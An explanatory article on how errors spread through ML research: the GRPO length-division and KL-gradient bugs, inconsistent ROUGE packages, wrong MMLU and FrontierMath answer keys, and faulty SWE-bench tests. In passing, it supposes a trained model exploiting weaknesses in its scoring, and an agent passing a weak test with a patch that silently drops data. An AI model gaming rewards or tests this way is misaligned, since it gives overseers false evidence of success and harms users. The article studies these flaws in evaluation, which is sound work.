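Liu and colleagues also looked at the PPO code in five public projects: the training libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, plus SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which are both attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All five divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't. This is an implementation flaw in PPO code, but GRPO's published formula includes the division, so GRPO code that divides by length follows the paper, and any flaw is in the design.

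The PPO error is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues guess that it came from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining code packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block harmlessly divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same line of code divides by a different number for each one. *DeepSeekMath* fits this guess, since it puts 1/|o| in front of a general formula that covers ordinary supervised training as well as PPO and GRPO.

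A comment in verl's source code is direct evidence that code moved between these libraries. The comment, on the function that calculates PPO's advantages, reads "Adapted from" and links to TRL's PPO trainer. But that function doesn't contain the division by length, so the comment doesn't show that the error also came from TRL.

The PPO code had the same error, so comparing PPO with GRPO in one of these libraries was unlikely to expose it. Answers could grow longer under both methods, and a researcher could easily conclude that reinforcement learning leads to longer reasoning.

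### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

The drift penalty is meant to keep the model close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from, so that it doesn't lose other abilities or exploit weaknesses in the scoring. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

where the average is over outputs y from the model being trained. Computing this exactly for whole answers is infeasible, so programs estimate it from the tokens that the model happens to write.

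Earlier methods subtracted the estimate from the score. DeepSeek moved it into the loss, which kept the advantage simple, and took the estimator from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. With r = π_ref(y)/π(y), it is

k₃ = r − log r − 1

*DeepSeekMath* calls this an "unbiased estimator", which is correct for the value of the divergence. The average of r over the model's own outputs is 1, so r − 1 averages zero, leaving the average of −log r, which is the divergence. The simpler estimate k₁ = −log r has the same average but usually varies more between samples.

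Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty and not its value. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a correct value doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. For any estimate k, the product rule gives

∇ Σ π(y)k(y) = Σ k(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇k(y)

The first sum on the right covers changes in how often the model writes each output, and the second covers changes in the estimate for an output it has already written. Automatic differentiation of the loss treats the sampled outputs as fixed, so it computes only the second sum.

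For k₁, the second sum is Σ π∇log π = Σ ∇π. Probabilities always add up to 1, so this is zero. A k₁ penalty in the loss therefore adds noise and no restraint at all. For k₃, the second sum is −Σ π_ref∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π). The two models have swapped places, and the KL divergence isn't symmetric. (Papers can't agree on which order to call "forward" and which "reverse".)

Tang and Munos regard even this restraint as an accident. Multiplying the r − 1 part of k₃ by any constant λ leaves the average value unchanged but multiplies the gradient by λ. Setting λ = 1 gives GRPO's penalty, and setting λ = 0 gives none. The estimate k₂ = ½(log r)² has the right gradient even though its average value is wrong.

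A model that chooses between two tokens, A and B, shows the size of the error. The model gives A probability p, and the reference model gives it probability q. If the log-odds of A is the only parameter, the correct gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two models' log-odds, while k₃ gives p − q. The table lists how strongly each gradient pulls the model back towards the reference.

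| Reference's probability for A | Model's probability for A | Correct pull | Pull from k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.198 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.490 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.149 | 0.490 |

The error hardly matters when the models are close, but when they are far apart, the pull can be ten times too strong or less than half as strong as it should be.

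The swapped penalty also changes the final result of training. Suppose answer A is right and scores 1, answer B is wrong and scores 0, the reference model chooses each half the time, and β is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The best policy then chooses B about once in 70 billion tries with the intended penalty, but 2% of the time with the swapped one. The swapped penalty could help preserve the variety of the reference model's answers, but it isn't the objective in the paper.

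### How much the wrong gradient matters

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a weak penalty (β = 0.001). The k₃ loss and the correct gradient achieved similar scores for the same drift from the reference model. They think this is because the trained model stayed close to the reference, as in the first row of the table.

They then tested a case where the two models start far apart, training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters by minimising the divergence alone. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the k₃ loss made little progress. A version that also accounted for each token's effect on later tokens did better still. GRPO also omits that effect because it calculates the penalty one token at a time.

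Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, measured the effect on test results. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics with k₁ or k₃, placed either in the loss or in the score. Only k₁ in the score has the correct gradient. Putting k₁ in the loss made some runs unstable, and putting k₃ in the score made training collapse. GRPO puts k₃ in the loss, which was stable but did worse than k₁ in the score. On average, Qwen did 6.21% better in relative terms on mathematics with k₁ in the score than with GRPO's choice, and 19.06% better on college science questions. Llama did 15.94% and 3.65% better.

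Part of these gains could come from a weaker pull toward the reference. Shah and colleagues compared the two versions at the same β, but the same β can restrain them by different amounts, and weaker penalties gave higher scores in their experiments. They also found that the GRPO version stayed closer to the reference by the swapped measure and that the correct version produced less varied output, as one would expect from the two-token example. They say this doesn't explain the difference in scores.

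On a separate test with code, training without a penalty worked best. A penalty was more useful when the answers came from an outdated copy of the model, which is common in large training runs. In that setting, both k₃ in the loss and k₁ in the score prevented instability, and k₁ in the score, the correct version, again did better on mathematics.

So the error is harmless in some common settings but harmful in others. Tang and Munos mention concurrent work by Zhang and colleagues, who also noticed the swapped divergence and discussed it as one possible design. Tang and Munos call it a bug, and they have the better argument about GRPO, since *DeepSeekMath* gives the intended divergence explicitly.

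### How the penalty spread, and its repairs

Tang and Munos say the projects that may be affected include TRL, Open Instruct (another training library), the published pseudocode for GRPO, and later papers that borrowed it. One of those papers, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had identified the two division biases three months earlier. Its experiments set β to zero, so the KL error couldn't affect them.

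The formula also passed peer review. *Nature* published the DeepSeek-R1 paper in 2025, and Shah and colleagues cite that version as an example of k₃ in the loss. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, repeats the accompanying claim that GRPO uses an "unbiased estimation" of the KL divergence. That claim is true, so a reader who checks it may not think to ask about the gradient.

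DeepSeek published its own correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), 22 months after *DeepSeekMath*. It multiplies k₃ by π/π_old, where π_old is the model that wrote the answers. Averaged over those answers, the penalty becomes Σ πk₃, so the model's own probabilities are now inside the formula and automatic differentiation computes both sums. The paper blames the old version for noisy updates and unstable training. If the reference gives a token a 50% chance and the model only 1%, k₃ weights the token by 49 when it does come up, whereas the correct gradient weights it by 3.9. (*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds that a weak penalty or none may be best for mathematics.)

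Other teams switched to k₂. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), a paper on models that cite evidence, reports better stability and performance after the switch. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) cites Tang and Munos for the gradient and reports that k₂ was more stable in a test on Sudoku. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that verl's "k3+" option reports the value of k₃ but trains with the gradient of k₂.

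### What "GRPO" means in 2026

By default, TRL's GRPO trainer no longer divides by each answer's length, a change for which Hugging Face cites Liu and colleagues. It divides by the total number of tokens instead, a rule from DAPO. Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a copy of TRL's parameter list, marks the original "grpo" setting as "not recommended". Division by the standard deviation is still on. The drift penalty is off because several studies found it unnecessary, but anyone who turns it on gets the k₃ formula in the documentation.

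| Source | Length | Standard deviation | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | each answer's length | divides | k₃, β = 0.04 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | each answer's length | doesn't divide | corrected k₃ |
| TRL, default | total tokens | divides | off |
| verl, default | total tokens | divides | off, but the guide tells GRPO users to turn it on |

The verl settings come from its code and from nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a copy of verl's guide. The copy includes a warning that averaging within each answer can be unstable when answers are long. In verl's official guide of the same title, Dr. GRPO is optional and takes three settings to turn on.

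Smaller libraries inherit settings from different sources. EasyDeL's *grpo config* has the same option names as TRL and the same defaults for both divisions, but its β is still 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. siiRL's *Config Explanation* uses verl's option names and labels k₃ as the choice "for grpo".

According to Hugging Face, DAPO's rule doesn't fully remove the length bias because the total number of tokens still varies from batch to batch. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. A third proposal, Lite PPO, divides by the total number of tokens and replaces each group's standard deviation with that of the whole batch. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites the Lite PPO paper's finding that this method outperforms both GRPO and DAPO. Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO, a newer variant, still uses the old rule of dividing by each answer's length.

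To save memory, TRL can split a large batch into smaller ones and add up their gradients. Hugging Face warns that TRL then divides the loss by the number of tokens in each small batch, not in the whole batch. If one small batch contains 1,000 tokens and the next 10,000, each token in the first counts ten times as much.

Papers also use the name GRPO for different objectives. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) calls its objective GRPO but divides by the total number of tokens, though it describes the loss as "length-rectified". *DeepSeek-V3.2* presents its formula as a review of GRPO's objective but leaves the standard deviation out of the advantage. In May 2026, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* still divided by both response length and standard deviation but left out the drift penalty, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* kept the penalty and the standard deviation.

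Papers from 2026 also describe k₃ differently. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) states that the gradient of k₃ is that of the swapped divergence. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), published a month later, says that k₃ is unbiased for the KL divergence and that its low variance stabilises training. Both papers describe the value of k₃ correctly, but only the first would warn someone about to use it in a loss.

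A loss formula can change as libraries copy it, while papers keep citing the original. A researcher who trains with TRL's defaults and cites *DeepSeekMath* for GRPO has used a different length normalization from the one in that paper, and no KL penalty. Unless the researcher reports the library version and settings, readers who look up the citation will find a formula that the experiment didn't use.

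## Scores carried by citation: ROUGE software and MMLU answer keys

Researchers who cite *DeepSeekMath* for their loss may have trained with a different one, because the software has changed since. Researchers in automatic text summarization have had this problem for much longer. Most of them score their systems with the ROUGE metric and cite the 2004 paper in which Chin-Yew Lin introduced it. Many compute the score with a later program by someone else, and the score for the same summary varies between these programs.

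### Counting shared words

ROUGE compares a system's summary with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, even with other words in between. Papers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of the summary that matches with the share of the reference that matches:

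F1 = 2 × matches / (length of summary + length of reference)

Lengths are in words for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and in word pairs for ROUGE-2.

Suppose the reference summary is "The storm closed two airports" and a system writes "Storms close two airports". They share only "two" and "airports", so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 5) = 0.44, which most papers would print as 44. Some programs first reduce each word to its stem, turning "storms" into "storm" and "closed" into "close". All four words of the system's summary then match, and the score doubles to 89.

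| Summary | Stemming | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storms close two airports | off | 44 | 29 | 44 |
| Storms close two airports | on | 89 | 86 | 89 |
| The storm closed no airports | on or off | 80 | 50 | 80 |

The third summary is false, but it scores much higher than the accurate one when stemming is off. This is a design flaw, because the metric counts shared words whether or not the summary is true. The documentation for one implementation, Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, includes an example statement that gets a ROUGE-1 of 75 against a question that uses mostly the same words.

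In *Why is ROUGE so popular*, Reiter (2022) reported knowing of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice. ROUGE predicted usefulness poorly in a master's project that Reiter describes, and the few earlier studies Reiter knew of also found no good correlation.

### Several programs under one name

Lin's original program is a Perl script that is awkward to use from modern code, so other people wrote replacements. *Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b*, a 2018 report on a biomedical question-answering competition, contains an early warning about them. The competition scored entries with the Perl script, but the Macquarie team used a Python package for its reinforcement-learning experiments. On 5,000 random snippets, the package's ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores were generally lower than the script's. The package also lacked ROUGE-SU4, the variant the team wanted, so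 they looked for a combination of other variants that came close to it.

*ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) describes a Java replacement for the Perl script and compares the scores from the two programs. For ROUGE-2 and longer sequences, the script seemed to add 1 to every count, which the published formula doesn't mention. Ganesan chose to follow the formula instead. The effect would be small for long texts. For example, if a summary contains 20 of a reference's 100 word pairs, adding 1 to both counts changes the recall from 20% to 20.8%. It is unclear which program has the implementation flaw.

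Stemming makes a bigger difference. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating the sentences in which papers cite each other, reports that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points when its developers switched from Hugging Face's ROUGE package to files2rouge. The scores rose mainly because files2rouge uses stemming by default and the Hugging Face package doesn't.

A three-point difference is large in this field. On a standard set of news articles, two well-known models, BART and PEGASUS, have published ROUGE-1 scores of 44.16 and 44.17. Using a different ROUGE package could easily put either one ahead.

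*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, ACL 2023) reviewed more than 2,000 papers that use ROUGE to measure how common such problems are. Only about a fifth gave enough detail for someone else to reproduce the scores. Grusky also compared the packages' output with that of the Perl script and found errors in much of the popular software, including ROUGE 2.0. About three quarters of the citations to ROUGE packages were to software that computes wrong scores. Most papers don't name their package, so nobody can go through the literature and mark the bad scores.

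"Wrong" here means different from the Perl script, and a citation counts however small the difference, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of published ROUGE scores are badly off. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) reports rerunning several summarization models to try to reproduce their scores. Most scores came out about the same or slightly better, but a few differed by as much as 3 points. This suggests that the typical score is about right, but it gives much less reason to trust a lead of half a point.

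### Wrong answers in MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Its score is the percentage of answers that match the key. This calculation leaves little room for software errors, but the score is accurate only if the key is correct.

According to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), students collected the questions from free online sources and documented their work poorly, which makes the errors hard to trace. Some are copying errors, such as an answer given as B in the source but C in MMLU. Others are factual errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a question about which biotic (living) factor could affect a population's growth. The answer key lists the destruction of the ozone layer, but the correct answer is a sudden reduction in the animals that serve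 as food.

A few people had pointed out errors in MMLU in 2023, but nobody had counted them systematically. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports a manual check of 5,700 questions, 100 per subject, released as MMLU-Redux. It estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had one. The overall estimate includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers, so the share of plainly wrong answer keys is lower.

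In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to find errors in the MMLU answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all twelve chose the same answer and the key had a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models were right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts preferred an answer that neither the models nor the key had given.

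MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of the 63, so 29 were new. But all twelve models disagreed with only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected in the same set of questions, so a search that relied on unanimous models would have missed the other 60%.

MMLU-Redux had caught 34 of the 63 wrong keys that the models exposed, or 54%. If its 85 corrections are also 54% of all the wrong keys, the total is roughly 157, or 2.9% of the 5,406 questions. The true number is probably higher, because obvious mistakes are easy for both experts and models to catch, which makes their findings overlap more than they would by chance.

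When a dozen strong models unanimously reject a key, it is almost certainly wrong, as 63 of the 69 such keys were. That proportion is not an error rate for MMLU as a whole. The evidence is also weaker when the models agree less. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, identified 94 questions on which no model matched the key and at least eight of twelve models agreed on another answer. An audit found a problem with the question or key in 59 of them.

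### New benchmarks from old keys

Corrections to MMLU came out under a separate name and cover only part of the exam, so a paper that reports an MMLU score hasn't necessarily used them. Other benchmarks also reuse MMLU's questions. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, took many of them and raised the number of options from four to ten, using a language model to write the extra wrong answers. JudgeBench took questions from MMLU-Pro to test how well models judge other models' answers. It kept a question if GPT-4o's answers matched the MMLU-Pro key only some of the time, and asked the judge to pick the answer that matched.

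*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces six faulty JudgeBench items back to MMLU-Pro. The errors typically arose when MMLU-Pro's developers added new answer options. Some of the machine-written "wrong" answers were defensible, and in other cases the key pointed to the wrong letter. The correct answer to one distance question is 209.1 metres, but after the conversion to MMLU-Pro the key pointed to 198.7, so a judge that prefers the correct answer loses a point on JudgeBench.

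JudgeBench used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to check the automatic marking, but only to remove disagreements about format. Like the second model in INTELLECT-3's training, it could correct some mistakes in matching answers to the key, but it wasn't meant to check the key itself.

### The audit of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version after an audit that addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems.

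The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the details. Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 is an extra set of exceptionally difficult problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

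Students collected MMLU's questions from the internet, but expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's, and other experts reviewed each one for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI's second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A later Epoch article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be safe. The audit found four times as many. Expert review evidently missed most of the errors, even in the second round, perhaps because checking a problem properly takes about as long as solving it.

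It was also harder for outsiders to find errors in FrontierMath. Anyone can read MMLU, so strangers could find its errors, although nobody was clearly responsible for correcting the original. Epoch has published only twelve FrontierMath problems and keeps the rest private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but 50. The errors could therefore have stayed hidden for much longer if Epoch hadn't looked for them. Epoch also handled the correction well. It gave the benchmark a new version number, reported how many changes it had made, and linked to the old version.

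### Whether citation drives reuse

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used from 2015 to 2020. Within communities working on the same task, researchers increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. Many of the most popular ones had been introduced by researchers at a few elite institutions.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, looked at papers that introduced new summarization models at the 2021 ACL-family conferences. All of them used ROUGE as a metric, and 69% used no other.

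Researchers may concentrate on a few datasets because earlier papers cite them, but they would also do so if those datasets were the best available or if they needed a common test to compare methods. Few studies in the SMOTE literature use PR-AUC, even though a heavily cited paper recommends it, so citations aren't always enough to spread a practice.

The history of ROUGE suggests that habit and software matter more. Most papers report ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, but according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, nobody chose these three on the basis of evidence. From 2005, the DUC summarization competitions used ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4 instead, and measured recall rather than F1. A 2021 comparison found that the three usual variants correlate less well with several kinds of human rating than ROUGE-3 and ROUGE-4 do. The faulty packages also spread because they were convenient to install,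 and most authors who used them cited Lin instead of the package.

Citation makes reuse look safer than it is, though it is probably not the main reason for reuse. A reader who sees Lin's paper in the references will assume that the score comes from Lin's metric. The citation doesn't show that a later package with different defaults produced the score.

### Why rankings often survive

A benchmark with wrong answers can still put models in the right order. Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong and a model knows the right answer to a share a of the questions. On a question with a wrong key, it gets a point only if it makes a mistake and happens to choose the option in the key. With four options, and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, its score is

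score = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/3 = e/3 + (1 − 4e/3)a

A model's score rises with the share of answers it knows, as long as fewer than three quarters of the keys are wrong. If every error in the MMLU estimate is treated as a wrong key, 6.5% of the keys are wrong. A model that knows 90% of the answers then scores 84.4%, and one that knows 80% scores 75.2%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.1, but the better model stays ahead.

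The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied why benchmarks work despite such faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In 2024, Florian Dorner and Hardt proved that when labels are noisy and the labeling budget is fixed, it is better to compare two classifiers using one label for each of many examples than several labels for each of a few. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, an image dataset as large as ImageNet but very different in content. When the main model designs developed for ImageNet were retrained on ImageNot, they ranked in the same order.

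The recent audits mostly agree that fixing or removing flawed questions raises scores but changes model rankings little. Epoch reports higher scores and similar rankings on the corrected FrontierMath. This is good evidence because the errors affected 42% of the problems, although "similar" allows for some changes in rank. In *From Small to Large*, removing 125 flagged medical questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points. The only change in their order was that one of two DeepSeek models previously tied at 86.83% moved ahead of the other by 0.31 points.

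The medical result is weaker evidence than it looks. The auditor was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and it mostly checked questions that the leading models answered differently or that every model missed. Removing questions that models tend to miss raises every model's score, even if the answer keys were correct.

The errors that Yue and Vance found couldn't have changed the order of their twelve models. On each of the 63 questions, all twelve gave the same answer and were marked wrong, which lowered every score by about 1.2 points. A wrong key can affect a ranking only if some models match it and others don't, and a search for keys that every model contradicts would miss those cases.

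### Where the ranking defence fails

The calculation above assumes that models match the wrong keys only by chance. But a model trained on the exam may have memorised the key, including its mistakes. Another model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

In a hypothetical exam of 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong on 50. Model A gets 940 of the 950 sound questions right and model B gets 930. On the other 50, A matches the wrong key 15 times and B, which has memorised some of the wrong answers, matches it 30 times. B therefore scores 960 to A's 955, although A did better on the sound questions. If B had got only 700 of the sound questions right, its 15 extra points would not have changed the ranking. Wrong keys are therefore most likely to change a ranking when the models are good and their scores are close, which is also when people argue most about which model is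 best.

*Fantastic Bugs* (2025), a paper on finding faulty benchmark questions, reports that revising one benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second among the models compared. A team choosing a model from the original ranking would have rejected one of the best. Similar rankings on FrontierMath don't guarantee similar rankings on other benchmarks, so someone has to correct a benchmark's errors to find out whether they affected the ranking.

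The defence also requires the same scorer for every system. If one summarization paper uses stemming and another doesn't, only one paper's system gets the 3 points, much as the new Meta-World reward helped only the methods trained on it. Each package may rank systems sensibly when it scores all of them, but a table that combines scores from two packages may not. Most ROUGE papers don't name their package, so readers usually can't tell whether a table combines scores from different packages.

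Finally, a correct ranking doesn't show how good a model is. In an article on FrontierMath, Epoch tried to estimate how many problems were beyond the models of the time. Models had solved 57% at least once, and Epoch expected more attempts to raise that to no more than about 70%. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. But 42% of the problems had flaws, so some that looked too hard may have had a wrong answer on file.

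After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3. If every flaw in the first version had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57%.

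## Software repair: SWE-bench and its successors

Benchmarks for coding agents run tests on the repaired program, because a bug usually has many correct repairs and can't be graded against a single right answer the way a FrontierMath problem can. OpenAI helped clean up SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, in 2024. In February 2026 it abandoned the cleaned version and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. Both times, one reason was that the tests marked correct repairs as wrong.

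### From a closed issue to a graded task

On GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, users report bugs and request features in "issues". A developer may respond with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, often with new tests to show that it works. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned pairs of issues and pull requests into tasks for language models.

SWE-bench started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the ones that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. It then kept a task only if at least one of the new tests failed without the developer's fix and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks. An agent gets the issue and the old code but doesn't see the tests. Its change to the code, called a patch, has to make the failing tests pass and must not break the ones that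 already passed.

This takes hardly any human work, and it guarantees that the developer's own fix passes, but other correct fixes may fail and bad ones may pass. Suppose a calendar program crashes when it exports an event with no title. The developer's fix writes "Untitled event" in the exported file, and the test looks for those words. An agent whose patch writes "(no title)" has repaired the crash but fails the task, which is a false negative. If the test instead checks only that the export finishes, an agent could pass by making the program skip every event without a title. The user would lose those events, so the pass would be a false positive.

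Either test could work well for the developer who wrote it to check one fix, but it becomes a flawed objective when someone uses it to grade every possible fix.

Jimenez and colleagues listed "robust evaluation" and the freedom to solve a task differently from the developer among SWE-bench's strengths. These two claims conflict whenever a test depends on a detail of the developer's solution. In 2023 this was hard to notice because the best model, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks. With so few solved, many of the others could have been impossible without lowering any model's score.

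### Ninety-three developers screen the tasks

By August 2024 the top score was 20%, and OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench scores understated its models' abilities. One task came from a bug report that a library ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning that the setting was being withdrawn, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

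OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three reported a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. About 540 tasks remained, and 500 of those became SWE-bench Verified.

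OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to screen the benchmark's tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original version to 33.2% on the screened one. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

The two questions the developers answered covered only false negatives. If they noticed that a wrong patch could pass, they could mention it in a free-text field, but nobody asked them to check for this.

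### Wrong patches that pass

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches that GPT-4 had written for the full SWE-bench and that had passed all their tests. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the developer's fix. They blamed weak tests for 78 of the passes (31%). Of those 78 patches, 32 were wrong, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the developer's fix. For another 82 patches (33%), the issue or its comments contained the solution.

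Aleithan and colleagues subtracted both the passes where the patch could be copied from the issue text and the passes they blamed on weak tests, which lowered GPT-4's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. They also report 5.49%, but their counts fit 3.97%. Subtracting both groups overstates the fault in the tests, because a patch copied from the issue text is still a correct repair. Subtracting only the passes blamed on weak tests leaves about 7.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, they judged 25 of 112 passing patches wrong or incomplete, so the screening used to create Verified had not solved the problem of weak tests.

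SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's whole test suite on patches from three leading tools, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed. They then used tests written by a language model to compare passing patches with the developers' fixes, and found that 29.6% behaved differently. They checked 77 of these by hand and found 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches are incorrect.

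*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified by having models write plausible but wrong patches, then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. The change in ranking matters more than the lower scores because it shows that weak tests can change which system looks best.

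Not every rejected patch is clearly wrong, though. In Yu and colleagues' main example, the issue asks for a change in how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches fail the new test because they don't handle non-text passwords, such as numbers. The developer's fix handles them, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention them. A stricter test can replace false positives with false negatives. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model loosen tests that were too specific to the developer's fix.

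Some patches are correct but still not good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches that agents wrote for Verified. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cautions that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from Verified

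By early 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific details of the developer's solution. One test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue, so the test crashes on a correct patch that uses another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't include. One pull request had fixed three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the agent saw only one of them. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

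The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

OpenAI also complained of contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. This is separate from faulty grading, since even perfect tests can't distinguish a remembered repair from a new one. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the developer's fix or exact details of the task in some cases. The experiment doesn't show how much contamination raised their scores.

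Overly strict tests also favor models that have seen the developer's solution, because those models can reproduce the details the tests check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the name from a later version of Django.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI still has a page for the benchmark (*SWE-bench Verified*) but labels it "Flawed".

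### SWE-Bench Pro and the July audit

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tried to fix the known weaknesses. They collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and published 731 of them. The tasks are larger than SWE-bench's, with an average fix of 107 lines across four files. To reduce contamination, the team drew the published tasks from projects whose licences make companies wary of training on their code. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, plus the names of any functions the tests expect. They also reviewed the tests and dropped those that were irrelevant or too broad.

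The tests in SWE-Bench Pro still came from the projects' own history. But the benchmark had a good reputation, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted the *SWE-Bench Pro* paper in 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, added the benchmark to its public dashboard, which it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

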